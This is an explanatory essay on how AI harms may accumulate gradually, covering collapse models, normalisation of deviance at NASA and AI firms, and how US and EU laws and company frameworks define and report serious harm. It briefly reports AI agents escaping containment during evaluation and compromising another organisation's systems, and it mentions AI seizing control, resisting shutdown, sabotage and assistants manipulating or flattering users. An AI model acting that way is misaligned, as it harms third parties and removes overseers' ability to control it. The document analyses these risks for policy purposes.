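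Bales assumes that many people and institutions still share power at the start, that AI doesn't change the world too fast for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. The danger comes from harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people have the most power to act, but they may have less reason to than others because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

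In the numerical model, two harms together can raise the chance of collapse by more than the sum of their separate effects, even if neither makes the other worse. If each lowers the largest survivable shock by 30, either one alone raises the yearly chance of collapse by about 0.09 percentage points, but together they raise it by 1.8 points, ten times the sum. With heavy-tailed shocks, the combined effect is only about twice the sum.

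Bales writes that a polycrisis could lead to a small group holding extreme power for a very long time, or to competing AI systems making most decisions, instead of collapse. The second outcome resembles gradual disempowerment. He adds that a weakened society would be less able to notice or stop an AI that tried to seize control. In that case, accumulated harm would make a decisive event more likely, so evidence for one of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses would not count against the other.

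### How organisations get used to danger

Organisations that are supposed to prevent disasters can also lose their margin of safety gradually. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding these seals. They added heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA also waived its own requirements for the seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible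 happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

The process does not require anyone to be reckless. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damaged seals was often followed by flights with little or no damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too unusual to happen again. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

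The space shuttle's record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38%.

Senior reviewers knew about the erosion but relied on the project engineers' analysis of it, so each review tended to confirm the previous judgement. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it did not require anyone to hide the problem. After the disaster, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety staff still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. NASA had also learned to accept foam debris, and seventeen years after Challenger it lost the shuttle Columbia because a piece of foam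 struck it during launch.

The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen (1997) described such drift more generally in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Psych Safety's summary, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, describes an organisation moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Staff constantly make small adjustments to get their work done. Because managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, these adjustments tend to move the organisation towards the unsafe boundary. Backup protections can hide how close it is to that boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs.

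#### Parallels at AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same conditions exist at the leading AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like a delay. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people take this as evidence that both the model and its safety tests are sound. Several safety researchers have left such companies and publicly said that products took priority over safety. The companies also write, apply and enforce many of their own safety policies. The paper compares this to the arrangement at Boeing, where employees did much of the safety certification for the US aviation regulator before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

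They also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that OpenAI had grown used to such failures.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Organisations learning under difficult conditions could show the same policy changes and departures. All three of their historical cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, ended badly, so they cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The paper usefully proposes testing for drift by comparing successive versions of each company's safety policies with events at the time. Rules that loosen in response to competition would suggest drift, while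 rules that change in response to new safety findings would suggest learning.

### Weak points in the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh refers to a critical threshold for accumulated disruption but does not say where it lies. She says other work should locate it using risk assessments, history, expert opinion and continual monitoring. The numerical model shows that the hypothesis does not require a sharp threshold, because the chance of collapse can rise smoothly. It does require a way to measure damage, because a society's survival would be weak evidence of how fragile it was. Even with damage fixed at 50, society would have about an even chance of surviving a century.

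Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the whole process is too complex to track, and replies that this complexity is realistic and can help people decide what to monitor. That is a good reason to study the connections between harms, but monitoring them still requires measurements, and early-warning signals need long records even for a single lake. She herself calls for simulations and better methods of calculating how risks combine.

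Another objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a crisis can spread widely, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to recover. Interconnection can also allow less affected places to send help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that severe disruption is not an existential catastrophe if people can restore what they lost. The 2040 scenario explains why recovery would be hard, but it doesn't establish that recovery would be impossible.

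Societies also repair damage before they collapse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for local recoveries, and she says that society's capacity for self-correction diminishes, so Jedlička's complaint in *Why do we need social singularity* that she leaves repair out is slightly unfair. But she doesn't give a rate for either, and the outcome depends on those rates. In the numerical model, if society adds one unit of damage a year and repairs 5% of the total, damage levels off at 20 and the yearly chance of collapse is about 1 in 3,000. With only 2% repaired, damage levels off at 50 and the chance rises to 1 in 150.

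Repair may also vary from place to place. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protections could help it absorb job losses, so damage might not build up everywhere at once. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may simply have been lucky.

AI could itself make society more resilient by improving cyber defence, detecting disinformation or helping governments do more. Bales acknowledges these possibilities but sets them aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly. That is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. The same use of AI might also bring both benefits and dangers. *Expert Assessment (2025)*, a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI may make farming more efficient while reducing the variety of crops and methods that helps farmers survive a bad year. This loss of resilience would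 then be hard to notice while average harvests were improving.

Finally, almost any harm could count as a contribution to some eventual collapse. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications and that her scenario includes only those with significant effects on whole systems, but she offers no test for telling them apart. One possible test, based on the numerical model, is whether a harm lowers the size of the shock that society can survive or slows its repair. Replacing the last engineers who can run the power grid by hand would meet this test because it could make a blackout much worse, even if it wronged nobody. A biased hiring program can do serious wrong without affecting how a country copes with a blackout, so it would not count as a contribution to that kind of collapse.

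### Why there may be no useful warning

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to policy in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She responds to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on advanced AI. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks but less so for some accumulative ones.

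Vredenburgh's model case is a financial crisis. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. The warning came only when reserves were so low that the whole system was vulnerable. She therefore recommends stress tests, in which regulators work out whether banks could survive a sudden shock. These tests estimate the remaining safety margin directly, without adding up every past harm. A hospital could similarly switch off its AI tools during an exercise to see whether staff could cope. However, Vredenburgh says that methods for testing society's vulnerability to AI still need much more work.

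She also doubts that the precautionary principle would lead to a ban. The principle is roughly that governments should avoid policies with a large enough chance of very serious harm. One more AI system adds very little risk and may bring clear benefits, so the principle would permit it, even though it could forbid the whole series of systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes a related difficulty, which is that people want generally capable AI for its benefits, so most protection has to come later, in how society uses it.

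Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but think an ideal version of the principle would avoid it. Each year of development makes the next more likely and harder to reverse, so a government should also count the risks from later years. Eventually the total would exceed whatever limit the principle sets.

Judging the total risk can give a very different result from judging each addition to it. Suppose damage in the numerical model grows by one unit a year and the limit is a 1% yearly chance of collapse. The total risk crosses that limit in year 54, when that year's damage adds only about 0.1 percentage points. A government that applied the limit to each year's addition separately would not object until year 78. By then the yearly chance of collapse would be 11%, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that society had already collapsed.

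## How safety frameworks and laws define serious harm

How laws and company policies define serious harm partly determines whether anyone compares total harm with a limit. Two hypothetical cases help to compare the definitions. In one, an AI agent steals $1.2 billion from a bank in a single night. In the other, an AI assistant causes the same total loss by giving slightly bad financial advice to 20 million people over a year, costing each of them $60.

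### "A single incident" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "catastrophic risk". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

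The bank theft meets this definition, but the bad advice doesn't, because it is neither a single incident nor one of the listed kinds of behaviour. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not be enough to cover the advice.

A third case is harder to decide because the law defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident". Suppose AI agents take $60 from each of 20 million accounts. Theft is on the list, and a court would probably count the thefts as one incident if a single agent took all the money in one attack, but probably not if thousands of agents working for different customers each stole a little over a year.

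New York's RAISE Act did not originally require serious harm to come from a single event. The version the governor signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition, which requires a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments cut the casualty threshold by about half, but casualties from separate incidents no longer count together. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

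Both laws mainly require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report on it. Neither sets a limit on total harm. A company may include slow harms in its plan, but it doesn't have to. California's definition could still change, because SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to key definitions every year (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

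### What the companies track

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the leading AI companies wrote safety frameworks before these laws existed, and legislators built on them. The companies' definitions of serious harm are less strict about timing than the American laws, but they have a different bias.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so both the bank theft and the bad advice are far too small to qualify.

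Because of the "or" in the fifth criterion, a harm that builds up slowly can qualify, but even a very large one qualifies only if there is no feasible way to repair it. A loss of human influence that people can no longer reverse could qualify, for example.

The requirement that harm be measurable may exclude more of the harms that accumulate gradually. OpenAI requires tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm, but accumulating harm also depends on how much people use the model. Two identical assistants would get the same results on these tests even if one had a million users and the other had a billion, though the second could cause far more harm in total.

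OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in the 2025 version of its safety framework. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now addresses persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The company does track one gradual process, AI's ability to improve itself. One sign that this ability has reached the most serious level is that, for several months, a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

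In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the broadest definition, covering the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says this definition is not tied to any statute. Global systems could destabilise slowly, so the definition would cover the harms described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The policy's specific thresholds are narrower. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could automate or greatly speed up research, and one concerns AI that could carry out sabotage. The sabotage threshold comes closest to covering accumulating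 harm, because it applies to acts that irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, even if nothing terrible happens at the time. No threshold concerns dependence on AI, lost skills or weakened institutions, though Anthropic says it addresses other risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers manipulation. The previous version defined it as misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A campaign of many small messages could meet that definition. But the company classes manipulation as misuse, so an assistant that gradually made millions of people overconfident, without anyone intending it, would probably not be covered. Google DeepMind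 mentions "structural risks" mainly as one way that AI that speeds up AI research could cause severe harm, and sets no separate threshold for them.

Under the same framework, Google DeepMind compares an updated model with the last version that went through a full assessment, rather than the version just before it. This helps detect capabilities that grow gradually over several updates, but it doesn't track whether the harm a model has done is also growing.

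### Europe's wider definitions

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming accumulating harm in law. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, if they do so through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. Recital 29, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but creates no duties, says such harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time".

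The ban could apply to a companion chatbot that deceives a lonely user into buying small extras every day until their savings are gone, because the purchases together do significant harm even though no single one does. It is less likely to apply to the financial assistant, because giving poor advice is not the same as manipulating people. Even if the assistant did deceive people, a court would have to decide whether a loss of $60 each was significant. The recital refers to harm that builds up over time, while most of the assistant's harm adds up across people. However, Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so a court might be able to count the group's total loss.

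A separate part of the EU AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. This includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition doesn't require a single incident or set a minimum number of deaths.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk. A risk may compound or set off other risks, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or develop quickly, though speed isn't required. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, including influence built up over several turns of a conversation. They must also look for other systemic risks, considering matters such as public mental health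 and concentration of power. A company could identify a slow harm as a systemic risk this way, but it has a good deal of freedom to conclude otherwise.

The Code has already led OpenAI to cover more risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, includes the manipulation risks that OpenAI had left out of its own framework a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set severity levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for harm that accumulates, provided the monitoring tracks totals as well as individual violations.

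| Law or policy | Could many small acts meet its definition? | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if they form a single incident | Publish a risk plan, assess catastrophic risk and report incidents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if the result is severe, new, measurable and impossible to repair | Add safeguards before release and, at the highest level, halt development until it has specified adequate ones |
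| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes under the general definition, but the specific thresholds cover few such harms | Publish a risk report every three to six months and justify the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Possibly, for deliberate manipulation | Assess the model and reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release |
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes | Keep such systems off the market |
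| EU rules on systemic risk | Yes, if the risk comes from a highly capable model and can spread widely | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |

The company policies in the table are voluntary, although the American laws and the EU Act now require developers to have policies of this kind.

### How reporting systems count

Reporting duties are more closely tied to events than the definitions are. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These incidents include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that injures someone. In New York, the report must give the incident's date and explain why the incident qualifies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible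 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

A harm that built up over three years has no obvious date, so it is unclear when the 15 days would begin. The developer might also never find anything to report. At OpenAI, staff first decide whether an "event" qualifies as a safety incident and only then investigate its cause. If every reply is acceptable on its own, no event qualifies, and the harm that built up across the replies is not investigated.

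The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which helps cover damage that appears long after the system's output. But the definition requires an incident or malfunction, and an assistant that flatters its users may be working as its developer intended.

Public databases have a similar limitation. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, defines an incident as an alleged event in which AI harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. It lists close repetitions of a known incident as "variants" under the first one. This keeps the database readable, but ten thousand similar harms may appear as a single incident. The OECD uses a wider definition that includes a "series of events", so its database could record an accumulating harm as one entry. Both databases rely heavily on news coverage, and journalists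 are more likely to report a database deleted in nine seconds than a program that becomes slightly harder to maintain every week.

Regulators can require reports of both single events and accumulated harm, as they do for medicines. American drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. They must also submit periodic reports, every three months at first, that compile the side effects they have learned of. A side effect too mild for an urgent report can still stand out when it appears four hundred times. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Legislators could add a count of smaller harms without creating a new reporting system.

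### Cumulative impact in environmental law

For more than forty years, American environmental law had a test for cumulative harm. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules that required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. The rules stated that serious damage could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". They also barred agencies from making a project seem insignificant by dividing it into small parts.

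In practice, an agency had to choose an affected resource, such as a river, then decide how large an area and how long a period to consider. It listed the other projects affecting that resource and estimated the combined effect. In the minimal model's terms, the agency had to estimate the damage stock as well as the new load.

A dispute over an airport near Zion National Park in Utah shows the difference. The Federal Aviation Administration compared the noise from a proposed airport with that from the one it would replace, and found the increase insignificant. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency also had to consider the combined noise from all flights over the park, because a small increase might matter in a place that was already noisy.

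The agency then carried out a fuller study and approved the airport, which opened in 2011. The law did not forbid agencies to add to the total impact once they had studied it, but a study could expose a problem early enough for officials or voters to act.

The test was also hard to apply. Agencies had to predict other people's projects, and opponents could nearly always name another project that the agency had left out. Agencies protected themselves by writing longer studies. The council found that by the late 2010s a full environmental study took four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages, although cumulative impact was only one of the reasons for this.

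The first Trump administration removed the test in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to propose withdrawing its rules, and in February the council announced the repeal of all of them, including the cumulative impact test. The repeal took effect that April, and the council made it final in January 2026. The Supreme Court also narrowed the reviews in May 2025, when it ruled that an agency considering a railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate oil drilling and refining projects that the railway might encourage.

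The 1970 act is still in force, so agencies must study a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, but they now follow their own procedures. Some states kept their own versions of the test. California still requires cumulative impact analysis for many building projects, although its AI law counts only single incidents.

### Emission budgets

An emission budget goes further than a cumulative impact study because it limits the total. In 1990 the US Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010. The government issued tradable allowances of one ton each. Every plant had to measure its emissions continuously and hand in enough allowances to cover them. A company that fell short paid a penalty for each excess ton and lost allowances from the following year. By 2010, emissions had fallen to about 5 million tons, although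 later rules and cheaper low-sulphur coal also contributed.

Congress capped total pollution, and a regulator only had to check each plant's metered emissions against its allowances. Nobody had to prove that a particular plant had killed a particular lake. A damage budget for AI agents would work in much the same way.

An annual cap suits damage that heals, but when damage is permanent the limit has to apply to the total over all years. Climate scientists use this kind of limit for carbon dioxide because warming depends mostly on how much people have emitted altogether. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At the rate of emissions then, about 40 billion tonnes a year, that amount would last twelve and a half years.

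Governments have never agreed on how to divide this budget. If every person received an equal share, the United States would get about 21 billion tonnes. If countries received shares in proportion to their recent emissions, it would get about 60 billion. If the division also counted emissions since 1850, the United States would already have used more than its share. Scientists can help set the total, but they can't determine scientifically which division is fair. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and nothing guarantees that the targets add up to the budget.

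### Events or totals?

Defining serious harm by events has practical advantages. A company can tell when it has to act because the event has a date. Investigators can examine logs to find out which model was involved. A court can fine a company for missing a deadline much more easily than for contributing slightly to a national decline in trust. A law that covers every diffuse harm may also be so vague that companies can't tell how to comply and regulators can punish whomever they like.

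However, these advantages don't help with harms that never produce a qualifying event. A company could comply with SB 53 while its products caused $1.2 billion of damage through separate losses of $60 each. Narrow definitions can also shape what companies measure, since a safety team with limited time will probably start with what the law requires.

The main difficulty with limits on totals is deciding how much responsibility each contributor bears. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and society would accept a total of 1%. The total is 3%, but each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would still leave 2.7%.

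The companies' own frameworks allow for this kind of reasoning. Google DeepMind notes that releasing its model probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but if every company judges only what it adds to the risk the others have already created, nobody is responsible for the 3%.

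Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It changed that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This makes the shared risk more visible but doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies would probably have to govern all the leading developers.

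Courts have occasionally divided responsibility without tracing each harm to its source. In 1980 the California Supreme Court considered claims by women who had developed tumours after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later most of the women could not show which one had made the pills their mothers took. The court ruled that each manufacturer could be held liable in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that its pills were not involved.

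That approach worked because the pills were essentially identical, so a company with 20% of sales had probably caused about 20% of the harm. AI assistants differ from one another, so one with 20% of the users might cause half of the unhealthy dependence, or almost none. To divide responsibility by harm instead of market share, regulators would need comparable measurements from every company, such as the results of the same long-term trial on each assistant.

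A law could treat countable harms as a single event once their total passes a threshold. For example, it might require developers to add up the money that customers lose through unauthorised actions by AI agents, and apply the duties for a catastrophic incident once losses pass $1 billion in twelve months. The reporting deadline would then have a clear start date, the day the total passed the threshold. Regulators would also have to add up losses across companies, because otherwise ten developers could each cause $900 million in losses without triggering the duties. This method works for money, and perhaps for injuries, but a law can't set a similar threshold for lost trust or judgement until someone finds a way to measure them.
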